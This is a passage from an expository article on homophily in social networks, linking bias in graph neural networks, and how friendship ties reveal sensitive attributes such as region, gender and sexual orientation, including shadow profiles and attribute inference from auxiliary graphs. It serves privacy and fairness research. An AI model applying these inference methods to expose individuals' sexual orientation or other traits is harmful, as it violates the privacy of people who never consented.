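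The same-group edge shares come from *FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a fairer form of message passing. The average number of ties follows from the node and edge counts in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The last two columns of the table show how much more likely a tie is for a same-group pair than for a mixed pair, calculated from the two-block random graph on the assumption that both groups have the same number of ties per person.

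| Graph | Nodes | Ties per node | Same-group edge share | Ratio of p to q, groups 50/50 | Ratio of p to q, groups 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 18 | 95.06% | 19 | 12 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 16 | 95.30% | 20 | 12 |
| NBA | 403 | 53 | 72.37% | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Random mixing would give a same-group share of 50% for equal groups and 62.5% for a 75/25 split. To reach 95% by chance, one region would need more than 97% of the users, so linking bias in Pokec is very strong for any plausible split. The NBA figure is less clear, because chance alone would produce 72% if 83% of the players were American. Roughly three quarters of the league's players were American at the time, so the 75/25 column is more realistic. It gives the NBA network an assortativity of about 0.26, against 0.87 for the Pokec graphs. Correcting for group size removes much of the NBA network's apparent homophily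 and still leaves it less divided than the Pokec graphs.

Unlike most sensitive attributes, region is partly geography. Slovak users mostly know people who live near them, so friendships would cluster by region even if nobody cared where anyone came from. The sampling may add to this clustering, because researchers sampled users by province and the graphs omit friendships with anyone outside the sample. A 95% share of same-region friendships is therefore weak evidence of prejudice between regions.

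Distance cannot separate men from women in the same way, because both live in every town. Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, built a new version of the Pokec data with gender as the sensitive attribute. They chose gender partly because region takes many values in the full network and is missing for many users. Their version has 69,949 users in five occupational groups and about 130,000 friendships, an average of fewer than four per user. They report a homophily of 0.38, which is the share of friendships between people in the same occupational group. It does not measure division by gender, so it is not comparable with the 95% for region.

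Loveland and colleagues report that 75% of edges in Pokec-n join users with the same label, while 96% join users from the same region. In the NBA network, 40% of edges join players with the same salary label and 73% join players of the same nationality. In both graphs, edges more often join nodes that share the sensitive attribute, which should not affect the prediction, than nodes that share the label the model has to predict.

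As with the Credit graph, researchers created the edges in the popular German and Bail graphs by linking similar records of loan applicants or defendants. These edges are not social ties, so the shares that connect members of the same group don't show how people form ties.

### Differences within a network

The 95% average for same-region friendships in Pokec might describe every user, or it might combine many people whose friends all live in their region with a few who have most of their friends elsewhere. If every Pokec-n user had 16 friends and each friendship crossed regions with the same 4.7% probability, about 46% of users would have no friend in the other region, and only 0.6% would have a quarter or more of their friends there.

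The real spread is wider, judging by the uneven neighbourhoods that Loveland and colleagues found. Some of the unevenness arises because users have few friends, but it persists within two steps of a user, where most neighbourhoods contain many edges. So some parts of the network probably really are mixed. Users who live near a regional border or have moved may well be in these parts.

Mixed edges make up a larger share of the smaller group's ties than the network average suggests, because each mixed edge has one end in each group and the smaller group has fewer edge ends in total. If a quarter of the NBA players are from overseas and players have equally many ties, about 55% of an overseas player's ties are with Americans, while only 18% of an American's ties are with overseas players. The typical overseas player therefore has mostly American neighbours, even though 72% of the network's edges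 stay within a group.

Places differ at least as much as individuals in how many friendships cross class lines. Chetty and colleagues found that 26% of low-SES residents' friends were high-SES in the fifth of American ZIP codes with the fewest cross-class friendships, compared with 61% in the fifth with the most. Differences in exposure explain 73% of that gap and friending bias only 16%, because friending bias varies much more between settings than between places. A model trained on data from one city could therefore be used in another where linking bias is quite different.

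### Which ties the network records

How divided a network looks also depends on what counts as a tie. *The Developmental Process of Peer Support Networks* compared two kinds of tie among the same classmates. When students named classmates they turned to for support, usually about two, 90% chose someone of their own sex in a first survey and 86% in a second. When they named friends, usually about six, the figures were 83% and 79%.

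In the Israeli data of Kretschmer and colleagues, students rated every classmate on six items, including whether they trusted the person, talked to them during breaks, phoned them or visited them at home. Kretschmer and colleagues added up the answers and sorted the ties into four levels of strength. Homophily by gender, ethnicity, religion and family wealth increased with each level of strength. The two weaker levels made up 74% of all ties. A network that includes everyone a student ever chats with would therefore look less divided than one limited to close friends.

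Other studies point the other way, as the table shows. The entry for Hofstra and colleagues covers native Dutch students only.

| Study | Attribute | Closer ties compared with looser ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kretschmer and colleagues | Gender, ethnicity, religion, status | More divided |
| *The Developmental Process of Peer Support Networks* | Sex | More divided |
| Hofstra and colleagues | Ethnicity | About equally divided |
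| McMillan | Gender, race | Less divided |
| Bailey and colleagues | Gender | Less divided |

There are plausible arguments for both patterns. Close friendships take time and trust, so people may be more selective about them and rely more on shared background. Kretschmer and colleagues also give an argument for the opposite pattern. If people easily become acquainted with others who resemble them, many of these acquaintances will have little else in common. Acquaintances from different groups are more likely to share an interest or have matching personalities, so they may have a better chance of becoming close friends. Kretschmer and colleagues' results favour the first argument, at least for adolescents.

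Age may explain the contrast with Facebook. Meta's *Cross-Gender Social Ties Around the World* describes how the dataset ranks each user's friendships from strongest to weakest. Adults' strongest ties probably include partners, siblings and parents, and families include both sexes, whereas teenagers naming classmates have no relatives to choose from.

Gentzkow (2020), in *Social Media and Political Polarization*, reports that Twitter users are significantly more likely to follow and engage with people of their own political orientation. Unlike a Facebook friendship, a follow does not require the other person's agreement, so it records one person's interest, and the two may not know each other.

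Even for a single graph, the treatment of tie direction can change the result. Loveland and colleagues count 729,129 edges in Pokec-n, while Qian and colleagues count 517,047 for the same 66,569 users, probably because the former counted each mutual friendship twice and the latter counted it once. This difference in counting could also explain why the same-group shares that Lee and colleagues measured for Pokec and the NBA are slightly higher than those of Jiang and colleagues. Counting mutual ties twice would raise the share if mutual ties were more often within the same group than one-way ties.

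## What a person's ties reveal about them

Friends tend to belong to the same group, so anyone who knows the groups of a person's friends can estimate that person's group. This can be done without a neural network, even if the person has disclosed nothing.

### Guessing from ten friends

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and 70% of everyone's friends belong to their own group. Maria has not stated her group, but seven of her ten friends belong to A and three to B. If Maria is in A, each A friend had a probability of 0.7 and each B friend 0.3. If she is in B, the two probabilities swap. Before anyone looks at her friends, the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio of the two cases:

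$$\frac{\Pr(A\mid\text{friends})}{\Pr(B\mid\text{friends})}=1\times\frac{0.7^{7}\times 0.3^{3}}{0.3^{7}\times 0.7^{3}}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{4}\approx 30$$

Each A friend multiplies the odds that a person belongs to A by 7/3, and each B friend divides them by 7/3. The three B friends therefore cancel three of the seven A friends, and the remaining four bring the odds to about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

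Not everyone's friends are as informative as Maria's. Among people with ten friends, some have five or fewer from their own group by chance, so guessing that a person belongs to the more common group among their friends is right about 90% of the time. The same guess is right for 70% of people with one friend and more than 99% of people with fifty.

The calculation assumes equal group sizes, independent friends and the same homophily for everyone. Real networks violate all three.

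If A makes up 10% of the population, both groups can have 70% of their ties inside the group only if A's members average nine times as many friends as B's. Suppose instead that everyone has the same number of friends and that 30% of an A member's friends are in A, three times what chance would give. Every mixed friendship has one end in each group, so about 8% of a B member's friends are in A. Someone with four A friends out of ten is then 82% likely to belong to A, although most of their friends are in B. With three A friends, the probability is 48%. Assigning people to the group most of their friends belong to would therefore misclassify most of A.

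Friends are also rarely independent evidence, because several may come from one family or school class. If Maria's ten friends were five pairs of siblings, and siblings always shared a group, her eight friends in A would count as only four observations out of five. The odds would then be (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, instead of the 161 to 1 that the simple formula gives.

Unequal homophily weakens the inference from ties to group the most. Suppose half of each group has 90% of its friends in its own group and the other half has 50%, which still averages 70%. A seven-to-three split like Maria's is about four times as likely for someone in the second half, whose ties give no information about their group. The probability that Maria belongs to A therefore falls from 97% to 60%.

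### What friends disclosed in practice

In *You Are Who You Know* (2010), Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues tested how well Facebook friendships reveal personal attributes, using 1,220 Rice University undergraduates whose details came from the university's directory. Their method looked for tightly connected communities around students with known attributes. When 20% of students revealed their residential college or year of entry, the communities it found scored above 0.8 out of 1 for agreement with the true groups. Given a fifth of a single college's members, the method found over 80% of the others, and over 95% of the students it named belonged to the college.

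It could not recover students' majors, even though friends shared a major 2.33 times as often as expected by chance and a year only 1.97 times as often. The table shows why. Its third column is an estimate that combines these ratios with the paper's modularity figures (the share of friendships within the same group minus the share expected at random).

| Attribute | Matching friendships relative to chance | Approximate share of friendships that match | Recovered from 20% of students |
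|---|---|---|---|
| Residential college | 4.49 | 49% | Yes |
| Year of entry | 1.97 | 53% | Yes |
| Major | 2.33 | 10% | No |

The students had 52 majors, so even a doubled rate of friendship within majors left most of a student's friends in other subjects. Rice assigns undergraduates to colleges at random, so their choice of friends cannot have determined which college they lived in. Ties that follow an attribute can be used to infer it, whether they formed through preference or opportunity.

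Sexual orientation is a more sensitive case. Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, then students at MIT, analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the university's network and published the results as "Gaydar" in *First Monday* 14(10) in 2009. Gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did, according to the data blog FlowingData. The technology site DaniWeb, citing the Boston Globe, reports that the students built their program for predicting orientation on 1,544 men who described themselves as straight, 33 as gay and 21 as bisexual. The program then classified as gay ten men who had not declared their orientation but whom the students knew to be gay. It worked less well for gay women and for bisexual people.

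Those ten men show that the program could find gay men, but not how often it mislabelled straight ones, which matters a great deal because there were so few gay men in the data. A program that was right about 80% of each group would label 26 of the 33 gay men as gay, along with 309 of the straight men. Only about 8% of the men it labelled gay would be gay.

Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, used a much larger dataset from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. They classified users by gender and by the gender they were looking to date. In a sample of the network, about 30% of friendships joined two users of the same class, compared with about 21% expected from random mixing given the class sizes. The tendency for friends to share a class was therefore modest.

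Sarigol and colleagues then hid the orientation of some of the million users who had stated a romantic interest and predicted it from the users' network neighbourhoods. As more of the other users disclosed their orientation, predictions improved much more for gay men than for straight men. The improvement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Going from no disclosure to full disclosure would raise kappa by 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men. Up to 60% of the predictions that a user was a gay woman were correct, but the method found only 2% to 4% of the gay women.

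The evidence on sexual orientation is still limited. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found seven studies that predicted sexual orientation from digital traces, and only two of them used network data.

### People who never joined

A platform can also hold data on people who have no account, because members upload their contact lists. Researchers call a file of such data a shadow profile. To test what a shadow profile could contain, they take an earlier point in a network's history and treat everyone who had not yet joined as a non-member.

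Sarigol and colleagues did this for Friendster, where user numbers record the order in which people joined. Predictions for non-members improved as the network grew, most of all for bisexual women, but growth made no detectable difference for gay women. Accuracy was modest. About 52% of predictions were correct for non-members with at least one friend in the network, while straight men alone made up 47% of the users who had stated an interest. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, a later study of Friendster, Garcia (2017) found that the orientation and relationship status of non-members were predictable. Each additional member exposed non-members more when members were more willing to share their contacts.

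These predictions also drew on patterns other than homophily. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports that gay men on Friendster were more likely to be friends with other gay men and with women, and straight women were more likely to be friends with men. Any regular pattern of ties can help a prediction, including a tendency to befriend people from a different group.

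Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, predicted where people lived before they joined Twitter. Each guess was the most common city among the person's friends who had joined earlier and used Twitter's phone app, which gave the company access to their contacts. Half the guesses were within 69 km, compared with 6,309 km for guesses based on randomly chosen users, and 32% named the right city. The random benchmark is weak because it draws on users worldwide, so guessing the right country would easily beat it. The study also identified friends from the people each user mentioned after joining, so some ties may have begun on Twitter and would not have appeared in anybody's contact list beforehand.

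Ties between people who don't belong to a social network can also be predicted. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) used Facebook networks from five American universities and treated some students as non-members. They then predicted which non-members were friends, considering only pairs who had a member as a common contact. According to a press release excerpted in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2012), the success rate was about 40% under certain conditions, which is high given that few such pairs are friends. The method also worked on a university whose data it had not been trained on.

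### When friends reveal little but their friends reveal more

Some Facebook networks show almost none of the strong gender division found in teenagers' close friendships. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, studied the 2005 Facebook networks of 97 American colleges and found that women's and men's shares of same-gender friends were close to what the gender balance alone would produce. At Amherst College, with 1,015 women and 1,017 men, 55% of women's friendships were with women and 51% of men's were with men. At those rates, someone with seven women among ten friends is only about 61% likely to be a woman, compared with 97% in Maria's case.

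Methods that predicted a person's gender from their friends' genders did poorly, but methods that used friends of friends did considerably better across the colleges. Altenburger and Ugander attribute this to *monophily*, their term for some people's strong preference for friends of one gender, whatever their own gender is.

A person's friends' other friends can reveal their gender even when their friends' genders do not. In a network of 24 people, for example, Gina and Hugo are each friends with the same ten women, and Ida and Jack are each friends with the same ten men. There are no other friendships. Each of these twenty women and men has one female friend (Gina or Ida) and one male friend (Hugo or Jack), so their friends' genders don't help predict their own. Of the 40 friendships, 20 join people of the same gender, exactly the number expected by chance, so assortativity is zero. But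 all the other friends of Gina and Hugo are women, so anyone who is friends with them is probably a woman too.

Copying the gender of a person's friends of friends gives the correct gender for these 20 people and the wrong one for the four popular people. Gina's only friend of a friend is Hugo, whom she reaches through the ten women, so this rule would classify her as a man.

Real preferences are less extreme. In Altenburger and Ugander's model, each person $i$ has an underlying same-gender share $h_i$ that varies around the group's average $h$:

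$$\mathrm{Var}(h_i)=\phi\,h(1-h)$$

The number $\phi$ measures monophily and is 0 when everyone in the group has the same preference. At Amherst it was 0.04 for both genders. With $h$ near one half, the variance is about 0.01, so people's preferences typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points.

People's preferences for female friends vary enough that the gender of a person's friends is a weak guide to the person's own. At Amherst, women's friends were on average 55% female and men's were 49%. If preferences within each gender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, the two distributions overlap so much that even someone with unlimited friends could be classified correctly only about 62% of the time. But the same variation makes the friends' own preferences informative. Being friends with someone whose friends are 60% women raises the odds of being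 a woman by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the friends count as independent evidence, seven such friends and three whose friends are 40% women would give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.

Altenburger and Ugander confirmed the mechanism with artificial networks in which people's preferences varied but neither gender favoured its own on average. In these networks, the genders of a person's friends of friends predicted that person's gender well, even though the genders of their friends had no predictive power. They also found that preferences varied more than chance would produce in all of the 97 networks, and found similar results for friendships that students named in American high schools.

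Ties can therefore disclose an attribute such as gender even when the share of same-group edges is at chance level, meaning the network shows no homophily by that attribute. Linking bias in the broad sense exists whenever who befriends whom depends on the attribute in some way.

Variation in preferences also distorts what each group sees of the other. Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2021), in *The paradox of second-order homophily in networks*, prove that if members of a group differ in their share of same-group friends, the members who are friends with people inside the group are on average more homophilous than those who are friends with outsiders. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are under 30 and all friends with each other, and Chloe also has one older friend. Counting each friend once per friendship, the young friends of young people have an average same-age share of 89%. The only young friend of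 an older person is Chloe, whose share is 67%. Estimating young people's homophily from the friends of older people would therefore give too low a figure.

### Graph models and graphs from elsewhere

In all of these studies except the one by Horvát and colleagues, the information came from other people in the same network. Recent work on GNNs examines what someone could learn from a trained model or from a different network.

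A model's predictions can reveal an attribute that the model never received. In *MAPPING*, Song and Palanisamy (2024) generated artificial graphs in which each node had two sensitive attributes. They measured how closely the features and the GNN's predictions followed these attributes using distance correlation, which ranges from 0% for independence to 100%. In one version, the features had a distance correlation of only 4% with the attributes after the researchers removed the attributes themselves, but the edges still followed the attributes. The predictions had a distance correlation of 17% with the attributes. With the same features and less biased edges, the figure was 13%. When the features were strongly related to the attributes, it was about 27% with either kind of edges. In this experiment, most of the disclosure thus came from the features, and the edges added a few points when the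 features were nearly unrelated to the attributes.

Earlier attempts to recover attributes from graph models usually required access to the model or its internal vectors, and advance knowledge of some of the attributes. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) shows that access to a model is unnecessary. A second, *auxiliary* graph, in which people's attributes are known, is enough to infer several sensitive attributes at once in a target graph from which the owner has removed them. The inference stayed effective when the two graphs came from different distributions, when the auxiliary graph had only some of its attributes, and when the owner had published the target graph under strong privacy guarantees.

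Song and Palanisamy list public research repositories, data brokers and breaches as sources of suitable graphs, including a LinkedIn breach that exposed about 165 million accounts. Restricting or monitoring access to a model gives no protection here, because an attacker does not need to query it. Song and Palanisamy tested only homophilous graphs, so their results do not show how much could be inferred from monophily alone in this setting.

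### Whose consent

Privacy rules usually ask each person to agree to the use of their own data, but this does not prevent other people's data from revealing something about them. Maria's friends exposed her group by stating theirs, even though she refused to state her own. Each friend's disclosure changed the odds by a factor of only 7/3, which alone would have left a guess at 70%, and no single friend could have kept her group secret by staying silent. With monophily, the people who expose her may even be strangers to her, since they are her friends' friends.

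Katharina Zweig, one of the four researchers behind the study of ties between outsiders, points out in the press release excerpted by infoDOCKET that someone without an account has not agreed to anything. Sarigol and colleagues recount that Facebook officials saw no breach of privacy in collecting contact data, arguing that members had submitted it voluntarily and it therefore belonged to the company. But members can consent only to the use of their own information, not a friend's phone number or sexual orientation. Garcia told Science News that the friends who upload their contacts have usually done nothing wrong, since people give out their numbers so that others can use them.

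Garcia, in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, calls these effects privacy externalities, meaning harms that an agreement between a user and a platform imposes on third parties. As with pollution, the people harmed are not the ones who benefit. The harm also falls unevenly. On Friendster, other people's openness exposed gay men far more than straight men, and gay men often have more to lose from exposure. Wrong inferences can hurt too, and people have little chance of correcting a guess they don't know about.

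It is unclear how far platforms go in practice. Science News describes a 2013 Facebook bug that shared the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users. Some users then found numbers in their profiles that they had never provided, which Facebook had taken from friends' contact lists. The incident shows that the company compiled contact details, but not that it inferred sexual orientation or politics. Garcia told the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, that nobody knows for sure whether shadow profiles exist, but that the ease of creating them is reason enough for concern. He proposes collective remedies such as international data cooperatives, because people who guard their own data cannot stop their friends from disclosing it.

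## What averaging over neighbours does to group information

Maria's friends revealed her group because they had stated their own. A GNN's input often doesn't include anyone's group, only features that differ somewhat between groups, like the video app among the six friends. Averaging that feature over friends revealed the age group of all six. Whether averaging reveals groups in general depends mainly on how many neighbours people have and how many of those share their group. If the neighbourhoods are too mixed, averaging hides the group instead.

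### One round of averaging

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size and each person has a single feature. Its mean is +1 in group A and −1 in group B, and individual values vary around these means with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Guessing A for positive values and B for negative ones is right for 84% of people.

Now each person's value becomes the average of their own value and those of $d$ neighbours, a share $h$ of whom belong to the person's own group. For a member of A, the average combines the person's own value and $dh$ neighbours' values, all centred on +1, with $d(1-h)$ values centred on −1. The new mean of group A is

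$$\frac{1 + dh - d(1-h)}{d+1} = \frac{1 + d(2h-1)}{d+1}$$

and the new mean of group B is the same number with the opposite sign. Averaging $d+1$ independent values also divides the noise by $\sqrt{d+1}$. Both the distance between the groups and the noise have shrunk, so what matters is which shrank more. The ratio of a group's mean to the noise was 1 before averaging, and afterwards it is

$$z = \frac{1 + d(2h-1)}{\sqrt{d+1}}$$

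The groups become easier to tell apart when $z^2$, which is $(1 + d(2h-1))^2/(d+1)$, exceeds 1. The table gives the results for ten neighbours.

| Own-group share of neighbours | Distance between group means | Noise | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 2.00 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 62% |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 82% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 80% | 1.27 | 0.30 | 98% |
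| 90% | 1.64 | 0.30 | 99.7% |

With 60% of neighbours from the same group there is clear homophily, yet averaging makes the groups slightly harder to tell apart. Setting $z$ to 1 gives the share at which averaging starts to help:

$$h^* = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\left(1+\sqrt{d+1}\right)}$$

Averaging makes a person's group easier to guess once the share of same-group neighbours exceeds about 62% with 10 neighbours, or 55% with 100. The threshold falls because more neighbours cancel more noise. At a 60% share, guesses are correct 82% of the time with 10 neighbours and 98% with 100. Without homophily, extra neighbours make the group harder to guess, and correct guesses fall from 62% with 10 neighbours to 54% with 100.

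Averaging can also expose groups whose members mostly have ties to the other group. If only 10% of a person's ten neighbours share the person's group, group A's mean becomes −0.64 and group B's +0.64. Guessing by the sign gets most people wrong, but a model that learns to reverse the rule is right 98% of the time. With ten neighbours, averaging makes group easier to predict in this way when the share is below about 28%. *Limits of message passing for node classification* (2025) reports a similar symmetry for block models, in which a GNN's performance depends on homophily and the average number of ties.

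*Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) proves a more general result for features with many dimensions. After one round of averaging, a classifier with a straight boundary can separate two classes whose means are closer together, by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{D}$, than they could be without averaging. Here $D$ is the average number of neighbours. The result holds provided the graph is not too sparse and ties within classes are sufficiently more common than ties between them. The paper also warns that averaging can hurt when the features are clean and the graph is noisy, as in the 60% row. Its classes are the labels a model should predict, but the calculation is the same for sensitive groups.

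### What a fixed mix of neighbours leaves out

The table assumes that everyone has exactly the same mix of neighbours. In the two-block random graph, chance decides each neighbour's group, so someone with an expected nine own-group neighbours out of ten may have only six. With ten neighbours, this second source of scatter lowers the rate of correct guesses from 99.7% to 98.9% at a 90% share, and from 82% to 75% at a 60% share. It also raises the threshold from about 0.62 to about 0.67.

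The effect of averaging also depends on how many ties a person has. Even with a fixed mix of neighbours, someone with three neighbours needs a same-group share of 67% before averaging makes their group easier to guess, while someone with a hundred needs 55%. *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks* (2023) studies this with a block model in which some nodes attract more ties than others. Its theorem guarantees separation of the two classes after averaging only for nodes whose tendency to attract ties is above a certain level. Averaging is therefore likely to reveal more group information about well-connected people.

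If the groups differ in size, their same-group shares $h_A$ and $h_B$ differ too, and $h_A + h_B - 1$ takes the place of $2h-1$. For two groups this is exactly the assortativity $r$, so one round of averaging multiplies the ratio of distance to noise by

$$\frac{1+dr}{\sqrt{d+1}}$$

The raw same-group edge share can therefore be misleading here too. Pokec-z has 18 ties per user and an assortativity of roughly 0.9, which gives a factor of almost 4. The NBA network has 53 ties per player, but if a quarter of the players are from overseas, its assortativity is only about 0.26 and the factor is about 2.

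Unequal group sizes also change the cut-off the model should use to guess a person's group. In a population split 90/10, where everyone has ten neighbours and same-group ties are four times as likely as mixed ones, only 31% of a minority member's neighbours belong to the minority. If a feature has mean +1 in the minority and −1 in the majority, averaging each person's value with their neighbours' moves the means to −0.26 and −0.95. Guessing by sign would then classify only a fifth of the minority correctly. A cut-off halfway between the new means gets 87% of each group right, slightly more than before averaging.

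The factor does not depend on the size of the original difference. If the group means are ±0.1 instead of ±1, guesses from the feature alone are correct 54% of the time, and averaging over Pokec-z's pattern of ties raises this to about 65%. If the means are equal, there is no difference to amplify, and a single person's averaged value does not help predict their group, however homophilous the network is.

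Even in that last case, random features in any finite network differ slightly between groups by chance, and averaging can bring out that difference by removing the noise around it. A model may also still make similar predictions for friends, as with Ana and Ben.

### Why measures of group difference disagree

In every row of the table, averaging reduces the distance between the group means. At a same-group share of 90%, the distance falls from 2.00 to 1.64, but correct guesses of the group rise from 84% to 99.7%. Averaging therefore appears to reduce bias when judged by the distance between the means, but to increase it when judged by how often the group can be guessed.

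Dong and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is a measure of the first type. For two bell curves with the same spread, it equals the distance between their means, so it would fall from 2.00 to 1.64 here. This may partly explain why averaging shrank the group difference in their first artificial network. The random edges in that network would also have reduced separability. In a strongly divided network, however, the Wasserstein distance can fall while the groups become easier to distinguish.

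For a trained GNN, separability is usually a better guide than distance. The model multiplies the averaged values by learned weights, which can easily stretch a distance of 1.64 back to 2.00 or more, but multiplying all values by the same number doesn't reduce the overlap between two curves. The distance still matters if a later step uses the values without rescaling them, for example if a lender applies a fixed cut-off.

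### How much homophily amplification requires

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2022 that homophily increases bias only when it is sufficiently high. They wanted to correct the belief that amplification is a general consequence of homophily, but researchers still often describe it that way. Lu and colleagues, for instance, wrote in 2026 that message passing repeatedly aggregates and amplifies group-related signals in graphs with sensitive homophily, without giving a threshold.

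They measure bias by an upper bound on the mutual information between people's features and their group, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The bound depends on how far the two groups' distributions overlap, so it measures how separable they are. Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which one round of averaging raises this bound. The printed formulas divide by a quantity that is not defined in the theorem and mix up the sizes of the two groups, and the proof in the appendix still has an error in one numerator. The condition is easy to rederive for a two-block graph.

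Let the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, with tie probability $p$ within groups and $q$ between them. Counting their own value, members of each group average this many values:

$$\zeta_A = 1+(n_A-1)p+n_Bq, \qquad \zeta_B = 1+(n_B-1)p+n_Aq$$

The weights that members of A and members of B give to values from group A are

$$\nu_A = \frac{1+(n_A-1)p}{\zeta_A}, \qquad \nu_B = \frac{n_Aq}{\zeta_B}$$

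Averaging multiplies the distance between the group means by $\nu_A-\nu_B$ and divides the variance in each group by $\zeta_A$ or $\zeta_B$. Bias therefore increases if

$$(\nu_A-\nu_B)^2\,\min(\zeta_A,\zeta_B) > 1$$

With equal groups, $\nu_A$ is $(1+dh)/(d+1)$ and $\nu_B$ is $d(1-h)/(d+1)$. The condition then becomes the one derived above, $(1+d(2h-1))^2/(d+1) > 1$. Like that derivation, the proof leaves out the scatter from chance differences in who a person's neighbours are, so its threshold is slightly too low.

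Take the school with 1,000 students, in which $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 0.25%. If the two groups are equal in size, the left-hand side of the condition is 3.1, so averaging amplifies bias. If the groups are split 90/10, the left-hand side is only 0.84 and the condition is not met, even though 95% of friendships are then within groups, compared with 80% under the even split.

For unequal groups, however, the condition is sufficient for amplification but not necessary, because it uses the noisier of the two groups. In the 90/10 school, that is the minority, whose members have only about three friends each. Jiang and colleagues' bias measure, calculated directly for this school with feature means of ±1 and noise of 1, rises from 0.23 to 0.30, close to its maximum of 0.33.

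Jiang and colleagues conclude that bias grows with the number of nodes, which holds because they keep the probability of a tie fixed, so each person has more neighbours as the network grows. In their simulations, a network of 10,000 nodes had about ten ties per node. For social networks, the number of ties per person is the relevant quantity, since people in a large country don't have proportionally more friends than people in a small one. In the simulations, the gap between groups that arose during message passing generally widened as the share of same-group edges increased, and it widened further in denser and larger networks.

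### Do group centres stay put?

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) give a different proof in *BeMap* that message passing amplifies bias. They split each node's vector into a part that would give fair predictions and a remainder, the *bias residual*. They measure bias as the reciprocal of the average squared distance between a node's residual and the centre of its own group, so bias is higher when groups cluster more tightly around their centres. By Theorem 1, one round of averaging multiplies the average squared distance by the mean of $1/d$ over all nodes, where $d$ is a node's number of ties, so if every node has ten ties, bias rises tenfold.

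Two groups overlap less if each contracts around its own centre and the centres stay in place. But the centres stay in place only if people have no neighbours from the other group. In the calculation above, with ten neighbours and a same-group share of 90%, the centres move from ±1 to ±0.82.

The proof shows that the average over all nodes stays the same in a random graph where every pair of nodes has the same probability of a tie, whatever their groups. This does not establish that the group centres do not move, because the average over all nodes also stays at zero when the centres move from ±1 to ±0.82. Under the proof's own assumption, half of the neighbours come from each group if the groups are equal in size, so with ten neighbours the centres end up at ±0.09.

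Lin and colleagues' Lemma 2 leads to the same conclusion. If a share $r_0$ of everyone's neighbourhood (counting the person) belongs to one group and a share $r_1$ to the other, averaging moves both groups' centres from $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ to the same point, $r_0\mu_0 + r_1\mu_1$. In a large random graph without homophily, everyone's neighbourhood has roughly this fixed mix, so the lemma contradicts the premise of Theorem 1 in the same kind of graph for which they prove the theorem.

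The measure also moves in the wrong direction in that case. With 100 neighbours and no homophily, the theorem's measure of bias rises a hundredfold, while the accuracy of guessing a person's group falls from 84% to 54%. Dividing everyone's values by ten would raise the measure a hundredfold too, without changing how accurately anyone could guess the groups.

The premise that averaging leaves the groups' centres in place is nearly true in strongly divided networks. In Pokec-z, one round of averaging preserves about 90% of the distance between the regions' centres and reduces the noise to 23% of its original level. Lin and colleagues' broader conclusion that message passing can amplify bias when neighbourhoods are unbalanced is therefore sound for such a network, although Theorem 1 does not prove it. Their remedy of balancing each person's neighbours relies on Lemma 2 and does not require the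 centres to stay in place.

### Evidence from trained models

Lin and colleagues also tested the effect on Pokec-z. They trained a two-layer GNN and a no-graph model with the same layers to predict users' field of work from features that did not include region. They then froze the first layer of each model and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict a user's region from that layer's output.

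Using the no-graph model's output, the classifier assigned every user to the larger region, even those who lived in the smaller region and had friends only there. With the GNN's output, it was much more accurate for users whose friends mostly belonged to the smaller region. The two models differed only in message passing, so this is good evidence that averaging made region easier to predict from the output.

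The no-graph model's output may still have contained information about region that was too weak for a classifier to detect. Suppose that two thirds of users live in the larger region and that a feature differs only slightly between regions, with means of ±0.2 and noise of 1. The best guess is then almost always the larger region, and a classifier would recognise only about 6% of users from the smaller one. Averaging over a network like Pokec-z multiplies the ratio of the distance between the means to the noise by 3.9, and the same classifier would then recognise about 63% of them.

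In Song and Palanisamy's artificial graphs, the predictions were more closely related to the sensitive attributes than the features were only when the features were almost unrelated to those attributes. When the features were strongly related to them, the distance correlation with the attributes fell from 73% for the features to about 27% for the predictions.

The fall from features to predictions need not mean that averaging removed information, because the features have many dimensions and a prediction is a single value. The experiment also did not include a model without the graph, so some of the rise in the other case may come from training on labels that are related to the attributes. The few points that the more homophilous edges added are better evidence, because only the edges differed. For the two attributes, 67% and 80% of these edges joined nodes in the same group, compared with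 57% and 65% of the less homophilous edges.

### Repeated averaging

A GNN with several layers averages several times. Each round shrinks the distance between the groups by the same factor, but the noise falls by less each time, because later rounds include people who were already counted in earlier ones.

Suppose, for example, that everyone has ten neighbours, and that a person's neighbours are not linked to each other and share no other neighbours. After two rounds, the person's new value is a weighted average of 101 people's original values. Their own value has weight 11/121, each of their ten neighbours' values has weight 2/121, and each of the 90 neighbours of neighbours' values has weight 1/121. This reduces the noise to 0.13, whereas an equal average of the same 101 values would reduce it to 0.10. The table continues the calculation to a third round.

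| Own-group share of neighbours | No averaging | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 82% | 72% | 62% |
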